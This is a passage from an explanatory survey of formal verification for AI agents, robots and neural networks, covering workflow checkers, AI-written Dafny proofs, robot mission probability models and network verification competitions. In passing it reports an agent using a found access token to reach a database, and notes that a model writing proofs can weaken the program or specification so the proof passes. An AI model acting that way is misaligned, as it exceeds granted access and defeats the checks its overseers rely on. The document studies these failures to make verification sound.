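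The proof also assumes that every action with an outside effect goes through the verified program. Moon and Varshney call this effect exclusivity, and they recommend a sandbox, which confines the agent's process on the computer, as a second layer of protection. The assumption would have failed at PocketOS, where the agent used an access token it had found. A proof about another route to the database would still have been correct, but it wouldn't have helped. For the assumption to hold in the shop's case, the credentials for the payment service must be kept where the language model can't access them.

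### Verifying choices instead of outcomes

A robot's program acts on sensor readings, which can be wrong, and the physical world is too varied to model in full. Fisher and his co-authors note, in a passage that Muehlhauser, in *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, quotes, that many developers find it useful to separate the important choices into an identifiable part of the system. The approach of Dennis and colleagues is to verify that part on its own. They write it as a program with explicit beliefs, goals and plans, where a belief is simply a stored statement such as "there is a human in this square". Then they change the property. Instead of G ¬bad, "nothing bad ever happens", they prove

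G B ¬bad

where B means "the agent believes". What they verify is that the agent never deliberately chooses something it believes to be unsafe.

In one example, Dennis and colleagues proved two properties of a robot that searches a collapsed building, represented by a three-by-three grid. Each time the robot consults its sensors, the model checker tries both answers, "human here" and "no human here", so the proofs don't depend on where humans actually are. The first property is that if the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found a human or that the area is empty. The second is that if it never believes that it sees a human, it eventually believes that it has been in all nine squares.

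These two properties alone don't guarantee that the robot finds anybody, so Dennis and colleagues add three assumptions: the sensors detect a human exactly when the robot is in the same square, the robot is always where it believes it is, and the human stays still. If the robot believes at some point that it sees a human, accurate sensors mean that there is one. Otherwise, it visits every square, including the human's, where the sensors would have detected the human. The proof fails if the human can move, because the two might never be in the same square at the same time.

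This division also reduces the number of states to check. In a larger version, a second robot lifts the rubble. Dennis and colleagues checked separately that the searcher sends a message when it has found someone and that the lifter, on receiving such a message, eventually believes the human is free. By assuming that messages arrive, they could conclude that whenever the searcher finds someone, the lifter eventually believes that person is free, without searching all the combined states of both robots.

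Their model checker, AJPF, also has the advantage of checking the code that the agent will run. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) points out that AJPF does this before operation, so it doesn't slow the agent down. However, checking the real code is typically much slower than checking a simplified model.

Researchers have also applied model checking to the decisions of a home robot. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes the Care-O-bot, which acted as a butler in a sensor-equipped house at the University of Hertfordshire. Sets of high-level rules controlled actions such as moving, speaking and showing lights, and the researchers verified properties of the decisions these rules produced. Residents could also build new behaviours from existing ones. Each addition could make an earlier proof out of date, so a single check before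 delivery was not enough, and the project included verification support for behaviours that users enter themselves.

Lyons and colleagues object to verifying beliefs, because what the robot believes may not match what actually happens. They also give examples of what a proof can miss if it doesn't model the robot's surroundings. Such a proof might show that a bomb-disposal robot has cut the power wire, but not that the bomb hasn't exploded. It might show that a robot never drives itself into an obstacle, but not that it never rolls or gets pushed into one.

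Dennis and colleagues accept that their guarantees cover the system's decisions and not its effects. They argue, roughly, that the designer controls what the system chooses, whereas nobody can verify the real world exhaustively. A proof meant to cover the real world depends on assumptions buried in a model, where users and even the modellers may overlook them. They therefore think it better to prove what the agent chooses and list the assumptions about the world separately, as in the rescue example. They add that the software often replaces a pilot or operator, so people mainly want to know whether it would decide as a person would with the same information.

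This answer suits someone approving the decision software, but a commander deciding whether to send the robot in needs the chance that the mission succeeds, which depends on how often the sensors and motors go wrong. The proof about the refund agent has the same limitation. If a thief with a stolen phone enters the right code, the program pays 150 dollars to the wrong person, even though it made the right choice given its record. Because of the proof, the shop at least knows to look for the fault in the code service and not in the agent.

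### Checking a workflow before anyone runs it

Many developers build language-model agents as workflow graphs. Each node is a step, such as a model call, a tool call or a human review, and each edge shows which step may follow. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that extracts this graph automatically from four popular agent frameworks. By comparison, describing one eight-step email workflow to SPIN, a standard model checker, took about 60 lines of hand-written code.

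In that workflow, the agent sorts incoming mail into urgent and normal, drafts a reply and sends it. The developer has forgotten to connect the draft of a normal reply to the sending step, so those replies are never sent and no error appears. A test finds the mistake only if it includes a normal email. Agentproof finds it by following the workflow's edges and prints the path to the step where the email gets stuck.

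To check a rule about the order of steps, the tool turns it into a small state machine that updates as events occur and has a state for "violated". It then explores every combination of workflow step and machine state, much as the shop's model checker added a fact about accounts. A workflow with 12 steps and a machine with two states have at most 24 combinations.

Xavier and colleagues tried the tool on 18 workflows. Five had structural defects: two had dead ends, one let agents take turns forever, one had a wrongly labelled branch, and one had a tool step with no tool. Ten failed a rule requiring human approval, though some of these failures are arguable because a low-risk workflow may not need it. These counts don't measure how common such errors are, because Xavier and colleagues wrote the workflows themselves and included defects on purpose. On artificial graphs with 5,000 steps, the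 structural checks took about 105 milliseconds. Actual workflows are much smaller (5 to 12 steps in this collection), so a developer could run the checks after every change.

A buyer should ask what "human approval" means in such a check. The basic version passes if there is a human step anywhere in the graph, even on a branch that never leads to a payment. An optional stricter version requires a human step on every path to a sensitive tool, and the refund agent needs that one. Even the stricter version shows only that the path goes through a human review, not that the reviewer approved. For one framework, LangGraph, the checking tool identifies human steps by looking for "human" in the name, so it would miss a step called "manager_approval" and presumably count one called "humanize_reply".

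The tool treats every branch as possible, so it may report a path that no real run would take. If the graph is correct, the tool won't miss a path. But some frameworks let an agent change its workflow while it runs, and then the guarantee no longer holds unless someone checks the new graph.

This method cannot check plans that the agent composes as it goes. A coding agent that chooses each command after seeing the result of the last one has, in effect, a graph with a single step that leads back to itself, and checking that graph reveals almost nothing. The proof that allows the model any output still applies, because it does not rely on a plan, but it can establish only the rules that the surrounding program enforces on each action during operation.

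### Proofs written by AI

Deductive proofs have long taken a lot of work because people had to write so much besides the program. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Boost Dafny's Developers Productivity* (2024) cites one verified algorithm in which almost 90% of the lines were proofs or functions used only in the proofs. Language models can now write much of this. In *DafnyPro*, Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 3.5 a set of supporting tools and had it add the missing annotations to programs in DafnyBench, a standard collection. It produced correct proofs for 86% of them, 16 percentage points more than without the tools. Two much smaller models with special training reached 68% and 70%. These figures don't measure the time or money saved. All of these models are now well out of date, so newer ones may do better.

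Choosing and running a verifier has also become easier. In *FM Meets AI*, Beyer, Lemberger and Wachowitz wrote instructions that let coding agents use more than 60 verifiers. They asked Claude Code to check a program for memory errors, and it answered correctly both with and without the instructions. Without them, it found no verifier installed and used the compiler's built-in checks, which test only the runs that someone tries. With them, it looked up which verifier had done best on similar programs in a recent competition and ran that one, so its answer rested on a proof.

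An AI-written proof requires less trust than an AI-written translation of a rule, because the verifier checks every step and rejects invalid proofs. The program and the specification still need protection, since a model can make a proof easier by changing either one. Banerjee and colleagues therefore include a tool that stops the model from altering the program's logic. A reviewer should also search the code for "assume" statements, which Dafny takes as true without proof.

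*The Formalization of two Computational Models in Dafny* (2026) reports that AI agents were very effective at small, clear tasks such as proving helper lemmas, but were weak on abstract topics and tended to add unnecessary functions. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) sets out a ten-step procedure for verifying algorithms with Claude Code, in which writing proof steps is only part of the job. The complete program must also pass the verifier in its normal configuration, where it can fail even when all the necessary facts are present.

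As proofs become easier to produce, the specification matters more, because an AI can now prove the wrong property just as easily. *MAGS* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that write both the specification and the proof. All 220 of its outputs passed verification in Dafny: 100 programs for graphics processors, 100 terminal programs and 20 robot controllers. The graphics programs and robot controllers also passed an independent safety check, but some terminal programs failed it because the specification didn't cover everything the check measured.

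People make such mistakes too. One of the sample rules in *Agentproof* is meant to ensure that software goes live only with approval. As written, it requires approval to come after the deployment. Under the paper's definition, moreover, a violation occurs only if a second deployment starts before anyone has approved the first, so a workflow that deploys once and never asks anybody passes. What the company presumably wants is

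¬deploy W approve

but the tool's rule language has no direct way to write "not before". No solver would report the original rule as an error, because it is consistent and the workflow satisfies it. Someone has to read it and notice that the approval comes too late.

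## Calculating the chance of success before a robot mission

Wheels slip and sensors misread, so even a robot that always makes the right choices sometimes fails to reach its destination. A model-based probability of success accounts for this because it is calculated from an environment model, which assigns probabilities to whatever the program doesn't control.

### A chain small enough to solve by hand

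Suppose the hospital delivery robot has to take a lift and then drive down a corridor to the ward. In each minute at the lift, it gets to the right floor with probability 0.6 and otherwise keeps waiting. In each minute in the corridor, it reaches the ward with probability 0.8, misses a turning and returns to the lift with probability 0.15, or gets stuck permanently with probability 0.05.

This is a discrete-time Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to another at each step. The probabilities depend only on the current state, so a robot that has missed the turning twice is no more likely than before to miss it again. Let L be the chance of eventual delivery from the lift and C the chance from the corridor:

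L = 0.6C + 0.4L

C = 0.8 + 0.15L

The first equation gives L = C, and the second then gives L = 0.8/0.85, or about 0.94.

To include the ten-minute limit, we have to follow the probabilities forward one minute at a time:

| Minute | At the lift | In the corridor | Delivered | Stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.240 | 0.480 | 0.030 |
| 3 | 0.136 | 0.150 | 0.672 | 0.042 |
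| 10 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.937 | 0.059 |

A supplier who believed this model couldn't promise that fewer than 5% of trips fail. But the result is only as accurate as the probabilities in the model. If the robot really gets stuck with probability 0.10 and reaches the ward with probability 0.75, the chance of eventual delivery is 0.88 instead of 0.94.

PRISM and Storm are probabilistic model checkers, programs that do such calculations for much larger chains. They can check a PCTL formula like the refund agent's, and they also accept queries that return a number. In examples from *Adaptive Human-Robot Collaborative Missions using Hybrid Task Planning* (2025), `P=? [F "success"]` returns the chance of ever reaching a state labelled "success". `R=? [F "success"]` returns an expected total, such as the battery charge the robot uses on the way.

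Model checkers can also handle Markov decision processes, which leave some choices open. Suppose the robot can take a ramp instead of the lift. The ramp always takes 12 minutes and works with probability 0.97. Taking the ramp then gives the highest chance of eventual delivery, 0.97, but taking the lift still gives the highest chance of delivery within ten minutes, 0.937. The checker also finds the lowest chance over all ways of choosing, which a supplier can promise without knowing how the robot will choose.

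The highest chance of success is useful for design because the checker can also output the choices that achieve it. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) describes a clear trend towards generating a controller from a specification instead of checking an existing one. Engineers can also trade off several aims, such as battery life against mission time.

### From a mission program to one repeating step

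A robot's position doesn't fit easily into a list of states. If an engineer divides a 12-by-12-metre floor into one-centimetre squares and allows 360 headings, there are about 518 million states, and adding a second robot squares that number. Lyons and colleagues therefore avoid listing states in VIPARS, the tool they developed for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency.

The mission's designer works in MissionLab, a graphical toolkit, and draws a diagram of behaviours, such as "go to this point while avoiding obstacles", and of triggers that switch between them, such as "arrived". Software translates the diagram into PARS, a process algebra, which is a notation for programs that run side by side and exchange messages. This removes the need to rewrite the program by hand for verification. The designer also selects ready-made models of the robot, its sensors and its surroundings, all in the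 same notation. The whole system is then

System = Controller | Environment

where the bar means "side by side". The controller sends velocity commands to the environment model, and the environment model sends back sensor readings.

Usually, a verification tool would have to consider every order in which the two sides could act. VIPARS takes advantage of the fact that both are loops. By static analysis, which examines a program without running it, the tool matches up the messages that the loops exchange and finds one round after which everything starts again. It then extracts formulas that turn the values at the start of a round into the values at the end. Lyons, Arkin and colleagues, in *Verifying Performance for Autonomous Robot Missions with Uncertainty*, give this one for a robot driving towards a goal:

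new position = r + [s(g − (r + e₂)) + e₁]t

Here r is the robot's current position, g is the goal, t is the length of the round, and s is a factor that converts the remaining distance into a speed. The robot's motors have an error e₁, and its position reading has an error e₂.

The sizes of the errors come from calibration. The researchers had a Pioneer 3-AT, a four-wheeled robot, drive straight lines of different lengths and turn through different angles, and recorded how far off it ended up. In the two-robot work, each robot has its own error distributions, because two robots of the same model may slip differently.

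### Carrying the position forward

The last step applies the formula in each round, using a probability distribution instead of a single position. VIPARS does this with a dynamic Bayesian network, which represents how each variable depends on the variables of the previous round. The network is much like the delivery robot's table, except that each row is now a distribution over positions on the floor.

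Suppose a robot makes ten one-metre moves along a straight line, each with an independent error in distance. The errors each have a standard deviation of 5 cm. Variances add, so the standard deviation of the total error is 5 × √10, or about 16 cm. If the errors follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the robot ends within 20 cm of its target along the line with probability 0.79 and within 40 cm with probability 0.99.

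A single Gaussian is a poor description of where the robot will end up if some runs hit an obstacle and others miss it. Suppose the robot drives past the corner of a wall without using its sensors, towards a goal five metres beyond the corner. In 6.7% of runs it drifts far enough sideways to hit the corner, and in the other 93.3% it finishes within 20 cm of the goal. A Gaussian with the same average and spread would be centred about 33 cm short of the goal, with a standard deviation of 1.25 metres. It would put only about 12% of runs within 20 cm of the goal, instead of the actual 93.3%.

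VIPARS therefore uses a mixture of Gaussians, a weighted sum of several bell curves. At the corner, it splits the distribution into two curves, one at the wall with weight 0.067 and one on the way to the goal with weight 0.933. Lyons and colleagues tested a corner prediction of this kind with 40 physical runs past a box. The observed share of successes was close to the prediction (test statistic z = 0.31). They call this strong evidence, but it is weaker than that, because with 40 runs and a predicted share near one half, a gap of 15 percentage points would also have passed the usual test.

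Obstacles whose location is uncertain complicate the calculation further. The robot turns away from an obstacle if it detects one and otherwise keeps going. A plain mixture doesn't record which positions led to which sensor readings, so the tool might apply the turn in cases where the robot had nothing to avoid. Lyons and colleagues solve this by giving each curve a colour tag and combining only positions and readings with the same tag.

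The number of curves grows exponentially with each round, so the tool keeps only the ten with the greatest weight. This makes the calculation fast, and many verifications take only a few minutes. But a curve that represents a rare accident has little weight. If the tool drops it and rescales the remaining weights to add up to 1, the answer can leave out a small chance of failure. Lyons and colleagues name this pruning, along with inaccurate calibration, as a possible source of their errors.

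For the last step, Tang, Lyons and Arkin (2016), in *Establishing Performance Guarantees*, used a logic solver, dReal, instead of the Bayesian network to process the formulas. The solver did at least as well and could handle one example that the network couldn't.

### Two robots and a hundred trials

For a single robot, the mission succeeds if

r ≤ R and t ≤ T

where r is the robot's final distance from its goal and t the time it takes. The designer chooses the limits R and T. The tool's output is a set of curves showing how the chance of success rises as the limits become more generous. Lyons, Jiang and colleagues, in *Characterizing Performance Guarantees for Multiagent, Real-Time Systems*, suggest reading such a probability as the percentage of a very large number of runs, in the stated environment, that would meet the criterion. They also explain why an average is not enough. A robot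 can finish on time on average and still be late in many runs, and a designer with one chance needs to know how many.

Lyons and colleagues tested the method on a military tactic called bounding overwatch, in which two robots take turns advancing towards a biohazard. The first robot drives to its position and sends "Cleared", then the second advances and sends the same message back, and so on through seven positions. In the laboratory, a red bucket stood in for the biohazard, and one to three dustbins were placed at different points along the route. The mission counted as a success only if both robots ended within a distance R of their goals and the mission took no longer than a time T.

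The group ran 100 physical trials and compared the results with the predictions only after both were complete. Where the tool predicted certain success or certain failure, it was off by at most about 0.01. For example, at the edge of the region where it predicted a probability of 1, the observed value was about 0.99. Where it predicted intermediate probabilities, the discrepancies were much larger.

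This is a good result, but the predicted chance of success depends on the radius. The tool predicted certain success only for a radius of about two metres. At 1.2 metres, the predicted chance levelled off at 0.52 however much time the robots had, and at half a metre the tool predicted certain failure. The prediction of 1 therefore doesn't guarantee that a robot will get right beside the bucket.

The trials also could not have confirmed a probability of exactly 1, although a single failure would have refuted it. Robots that fail on 3% of missions would still complete 100 trials in a row about one time in 20, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Robots that fail on 6% of missions would complete 50 in a row about as often. It is therefore better to read the tool's "1.0" as "at least about 0.97 in conditions like those of the laboratory".

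### A prediction of 18% and a result of 76%

The second set of missions used localization software, which estimates a robot's position by comparing laser readings with a map. One robot followed waypoints to a goal on two routes, with 50 trials on each. On the first route, with a 415-second time limit, VIPARS predicted an 18% chance of success, but the robot succeeded in 76% of the trials. Chance can't explain the gap, since it accounts for only roughly 12 percentage points either way with 50 trials.

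The likely explanation is that the time limit fell where the curve is steep, so a small error in the predicted time greatly changed the chance of success. Suppose finishing times follow a Gaussian with a standard deviation of five seconds, and the model puts the average at 419.5 seconds when it is really 411.5. At a limit of 415 seconds, the model gives a 0.18 chance of success, while the true chance is 0.76. These invented times reproduce the published figures. At 435 seconds, both chances are above 0.99. The model's error is eight seconds at either limit, about 2% of the mission, but it matters only when the limit is close to the usual finishing time.

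Errors of this kind were more common for time than for distance. Lyons, Arkin and colleagues (2017), in *Establishing A-Priori Performance Guarantees for Robot Missions that include Localization Software*, attribute this to the tool treating position as a random variable but measuring time only by counting rounds of the network. They recommend avoiding missions whose limits fall in the uncertain region, which is sensible if the designer can relax the limit or use a faster robot. Otherwise, a commander who trusted the estimate of 0.18 might cancel a mission that works three times out of four. The model was too pessimistic in this case, but an eight-second error in the other direction would have led the commander to send the robot on a mission that was likely to fail.

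A mission can come close to a limit on position as well as on time. The group also calculated what would happen on the second route if the robot had no localization and relied on odometry, which estimates position from wheel rotation. The tool predicted that the robot would always collide with something. After the group moved the final waypoints by 15 cm, the tool predicted that the mission could succeed.

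Lyons and colleagues conclude that whether a robot needs localization depends on the mission, and that designers can sometimes leave it out and get lighter, faster software. This seems right, and changing waypoints in a calculation is far cheaper than crashing robots. But buyers should be cautious, because if moving a waypoint by 15 cm can turn certain failure into possible success, a 15 cm error in the map might do the reverse. The group ran no new physical trials without localization, so this comparison depends on the model and on their earlier work with odometry.

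### Including software that already exists

Robot builders would rather use a widely available localization program than write their own. This complicates verification, because such a program takes one set of readings and returns one estimated position, while VIPARS works with all the positions the robot might be in.

One solution is to leave the program out and model its effect. Lyons and colleagues did this with the formula

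estimated position = (1 − k) × true position + k × odometry reading

The factor k starts at 1, meaning the robot relies entirely on its wheels. Each step multiplies k by 0.99, a figure from short test missions, so k is about 0.37 after 100 steps and about 0.05 after 300. This model is simple and fast, but it assumes that localization always improves, so it can't represent a robot that mistakes one corridor for another and becomes more confident in the wrong position.

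The other solution is to run the actual program during verification. The tool takes sample positions from the distribution, runs the localization program on each and builds a new distribution from the answers. This keeps the real code in the calculation but takes time. With ten curves, 20 samples per curve and 400 rounds, the tool would have to run the program 80,000 times.

The localization program, AMCL, bases its estimate on earlier readings as well as the latest one. To sample it properly, the tool would have to reset AMCL and replay the robot's whole journey for every sample. The group instead used a version that needs much less computation. They represented the position with a single Gaussian, ran AMCL only on the Gaussian's mean and added a fixed amount of uncertainty to the result.

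Because the shortcut uses a fixed uncertainty, the model can't account for localization working worse in a bare corridor than in a room full of landmarks. Its predictions were still closer to the trial results than those of the formula with k. Lyons and colleagues found the formula good enough for limits that the robot meets almost every time.

### What the models left out

The model of the two-robot mission assumed that every message arrives instantly and without errors. The robots need six "Cleared" messages to finish. If each message has a 1% chance of getting lost and is not resent, the chance that all six arrive is 0.99⁶, or about 0.94, so a predicted probability of 1 could be about six percentage points too high. The trials give some evidence that the assumption is reasonable in the laboratory, but radio reception in a concrete basement may be much worse. Lyons and colleagues say that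 adding communication limits to the model would be straightforward.

Physical contact between robots would be harder to add. In the model, the robots treat each other as obstacles, but one can't push the other or help it carry something. This is probably acceptable if the robots only take turns driving, but it might not be in a narrow doorway.

The earlier work also left out the human operator. The group soon addressed this in *Formal performance Guarantees for an Approach to Human in the Loop* (Lyons, Arkin and colleagues, 2017), which treated a drone and its pilot as one unit and calibrated their errors together. The pilot had to find a target for a ground robot, either by watching the drone directly or by using its video feed. The same approach can represent pilots of different skill levels if their performance is measured first.

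### Robots with learned parts

Calibration works for wheels because their errors follow a fairly simple pattern. A neural network that detects people in camera images can fail for reasons nobody has listed. Engineers usually model such a network as a black box with known error rates. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) describes earlier work that used a confusion matrix, a table of how often the detector gives each answer in each true situation. The rates in that work varied with distance.

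Suppose a detector misses 20% of people at eight metres, 5% at four metres and 1% at two metres, and a robot looks once at each distance. If a Markov chain model treats the three errors as independent, the chance of missing someone all three times is 0.20 × 0.05 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. But suppose everyone the detector misses at two metres uses a wheelchair, and it also misses these people at the other two distances. The robot then fails to see one person in 100. The error rates at each distance are the same in both cases, but the model's estimate is 100 times too low in the second because it doesn't account for whether the person uses a wheelchair.

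The way the model represents distance is another weak point. A model with a limited number of states has to group distances into ranges, such as "between four and six metres", while the real detector operates at every distance within them. According to *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, one earlier method allowed for having too few test images by putting confidence intervals on the error rates, but ignored this mismatch.

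Despite these problems, engineers already use the approach to estimate the risk of injury. *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (2025) concerns a robot that treats crops with ultraviolet light, which can harm people. The researchers described the robot in RoboChart, a modelling language for robots, and software automatically translated the description into PRISM. They calculated the probability that the robot injures someone as it moves from one row of plants to the next. The automatic translation partly addresses Lyons and colleagues' objection to rewriting software for verification, though somebody still has to write the RoboChart model. The researchers also had difficulty modelling the person, the robot and the detector with PRISM's single clock, because in reality each acts in its own time.

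In some systems, one component's error rate depends on what another component does. *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (2025) gives the example of a motion detector whose accuracy depends on the light level, which a smart lighting system controls. The researchers modelled each component as its own Markov chain and linked the two. They didn't know how often a large object would be present, so they calculated the chance of detection for a range of frequencies. A buyer can look up the result for their own site, which is more useful than a single number based on a guess.

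The same uncertainty applies to how a mission starts. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) divides a journey into a sequence of scenarios and calculates the chance of an error from each possible starting state. Suppose a car has a 1% chance of an error if it starts in the centre of its lane and 20% if it starts off-centre. If it starts off-centre with probability q, the overall chance is

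0.01(1 − q) + 0.20q

With q = 0.1, the chance of an error is 2.9%. If the operator knows only that q is at most 0.3, that chance is at most 6.7%. To keep it at or below 5%, q must be no higher than about 0.21, which the operator can check by recording where the car starts.

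## Bounding the output of a neural network

An error rate from calibration doesn't show which inputs a neural network gets wrong. For some networks, engineers can prove something stronger that covers every input in a chosen set. They choose a set of inputs X and a set of acceptable outputs Y, and then try to prove that

f(x) is in Y for every x in X

where f is the network. For the delivery robot's detector, X might contain one photo of a person in a corridor and every slightly lighter or darker version of it, and Y every output that gives "person" the highest score. For a network that steers, X might be a range of speeds and distances and Y the safe steering angles. Trying inputs one at a time can't settle the matter, because even a narrow range contains far too many of them.

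### A network with two hidden units

The main methods all fit a network small enough to check by hand. Suppose the inputs x and y lie between 0 and 1, two hidden units compute

a = max(0, x − y)

b = max(0, y − x)

and the output is a + b. A unit of the form max(0, z), known as a ReLU, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. The engineer wants to prove that the output is at most 1.5.

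The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which computes a lowest and a highest value for each unit in turn. Since x − y lies between −1 and 1, a lies between 0 and 1, and so does b, so the output is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove "at most 1.5". It is loose because the method treats a and b as independent, when in fact a reaches 1 only if x = 1 and y = 0, and b is then 0. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that methods of this family can make "stupid mistakes" because they overestimate so much, but that they work well in practice.

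One remedy is to split the inputs into two cases. If x ≥ y, then b is 0 and a is x − y, so the output is at most 1. If x ≤ y, the same argument works with the units swapped, so the property holds for every input.

Another remedy, linear relaxation, keeps the connection between the units by bounding each one with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. If z lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive, then

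max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

and max(0, z) is also at least 0 and at least z. Here l = −1 and u = 1, so a ≤ (x − y + 1)/2 and b ≤ (y − x + 1)/2. When the engineer adds these, x and y cancel and the output is at most 1, without any splitting.

### Branch and bound

Linear relaxation is not always tight enough. Let z = x − y again, and change the output to

max(0, z) − 2 max(0, z − 0.5)

The output rises to 0.5 at z = 0.5 and then falls. Interval arithmetic cannot prove that it never exceeds 0.6, because it gives a bound of 1. Linear relaxation gives 0.75, which is still too high. So the engineer splits on the sign of z. If z is negative, both units are 0 and so is the output. If z is positive, the first unit is exactly z, and the linear bounds on the second unit show that the output is at most z and at most 1 − z. One of these is always 0.5 or less, so the output never exceeds 0.6.

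Branch and bound automates this. The tool computes a bound, and if the bound is too loose, it picks a unit whose input could be positive or negative, splits the problem on that sign and computes a new bound for each half. It stops when it has a proof for every case or has found an input that violates the property. An exact solver keeps splitting for as long as necessary. Once it has fixed the sign of every unit, the network is a linear function whose maximum is easy to find. Some exact solvers give each unit a variable that is 0 or 1 and use general optimization software for the search.

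With n undecided units there can be 2ⁿ cases. For 300 units that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so a practical method has to rule out most of them early. No known method can always do this, because the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. It is NP-complete because a small network can encode 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r".

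If true is 1 and false is 0, the unit max(0, r − p − q) is 1 when the example clause fails and 0 otherwise. The first output is 1 minus the sum of all such units, so it reaches 1 only if no clause fails. The second output rules out in-between values such as p = 0.5. It is the sum of max(0, p) − max(0, 2p − 1) over all the variables, which is 0 only if every variable is exactly 0 or 1. The puzzle has a solution if and only if some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. A method that was fast on every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test problems built on this idea. The networks have one hidden layer, with one unit per clause and two per variable, and the right answers are known in advance.

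### How far current tools get

Worst-case hardness is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify the networks people actually use, and the competition is a better one. In 2026 its organisers ran 13 tools on rented machines of equal cost. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 467 networks and 3,373 cases, each with a network, a property and a time limit. The average time limit per case ranged from 20 seconds on one benchmark to 20 minutes on another.

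The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 cases, or 94%. The second- and third-place tools solved 92% and 79%. A case counts as solved if the tool either proves the property or finds an input that violates it. α,β-CROWN proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a violation in 1,182, so a high share of solved cases doesn't mean that the networks are safe. Nearly a third of the cases came from one benchmark of very small networks that classify sentences. Without that benchmark, the winner's share is 91%.

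| Benchmark (results of α,β-CROWN) | Parameters per network | Cases | Proved | Violated | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
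| Large image classifier (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of units that stay undecided over the input set matters more than the network's size. The tool proved every case for a network with 138 million parameters but failed on more than a third of the cases for transformers with fewer than 80,000. Some of the cases for the large network change only a single pixel, which probably leaves most units with a fixed sign. Transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU, and the transformer benchmark excludes images that a simple method could already verify.

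Another benchmark uses a program called Relusplitter, which rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same function but has more undecided units. The rewritten networks are harder to verify.

Verification can take a lot of computing even for networks trained to make it easier. One benchmark's proposer ran α,β-CROWN on six such image classifiers, with 10,000 test images for each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It ran out of time on 5% of the images overall and on 14% for the worst network. The timeouts on that network alone used almost 17 days of computing time.

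Building a good verifier now takes much less work, though. Vibecheck, which came second, was written over two months with Claude Code, mostly using Anthropic's model Opus 4.8, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool, still solved 46% of the cases. It searches for a violation, tries linear relaxation and stops if neither works.

The year before, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools on 16 benchmarks in the main track. The same tool won, solving 2,575 cases. The count was higher in 2026 partly because there were more cases, so the increase is a poor measure of progress. The best tools used the same basic approach in both years.

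### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier is software and can have bugs, so the organisers award 10 points for a right answer and deduct 150 for a wrong one. In 2026 only five of the 13 tools had no recorded wrong answers. α,β-CROWN had one, fourth-placed NeuralSAT had 94, and a tool still in early development had 955.

These counts somewhat overstate the danger because they include missing or invalid counterexamples. An invalid counterexample wastes an engineer's time, which is less serious than a false proof, since that can lead engineers to put an unsafe network into service. A bug that produced missing or invalid counterexamples contributed to the 955.

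False proofs are also harder to detect. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a tool that only reports "proved" gives them nothing to run. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they can catch a false proof only if another tool finds a violation. On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases, while the next best tool reported 123. ACT may be better at transformers, but it also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. The transformer benchmark's proposers had removed most of the images with a known violation, and they warn that it may therefore not expose unsound tools.

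The SoundnessBench benchmark addresses this by hiding counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss. α,β-CROWN made its only recorded error on this benchmark, and NeuralSAT made eight.

Sometimes the verdict depends on rounding. In 2025 the organisers counted wrong answers twice, once strictly and once accepting counterexamples that missed a violation by up to a millionth. The second count, of the same answers, raised the number marked wrong from 55 to 437 for the tool SobolBox and from 0 to 19 for the tool NNV. For 2026 the organisers decided that such a near miss earns points but can't overturn another tool's proof. Rounding also differs between machines, which matters when the network runs on the robot's own hardware.

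A "verified" result may also come from an unsound method. SobolBox gives "proved" answers after sampling the network and searching for extreme outputs, and its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. A buyer therefore needs to know which tool produced a proof and whether its method is sound. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check, as Dafny checks the proofs that AI models write. Until then, agreement between two independently written tools is useful evidence, but not proof.

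### Certificates from random noise

Randomized smoothing uses only the network's outputs, so it works on networks that are too large or complicated for branch and bound. It replaces the network with a smoothed classifier, which makes many copies of an image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy, runs the network on each one and returns the most common answer.

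Suppose the most common answer has probability p under this noise, where p is more than one half. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer for every image within a distance

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

of the original. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. Distance here is the ordinary Euclidean kind: the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

The formula comes from the worst case, in which a flat boundary separates the images that get this answer from the rest. If the original image lies at distance d from that boundary, the noisy image falls on the same side with probability Φ(d/σ). Setting this probability equal to p gives d = σΦ⁻¹(p). A change shorter than d doesn't reach the boundary, so the answer keeps a probability above one half. A standard result in statistics shows that no other shape of boundary is worse.

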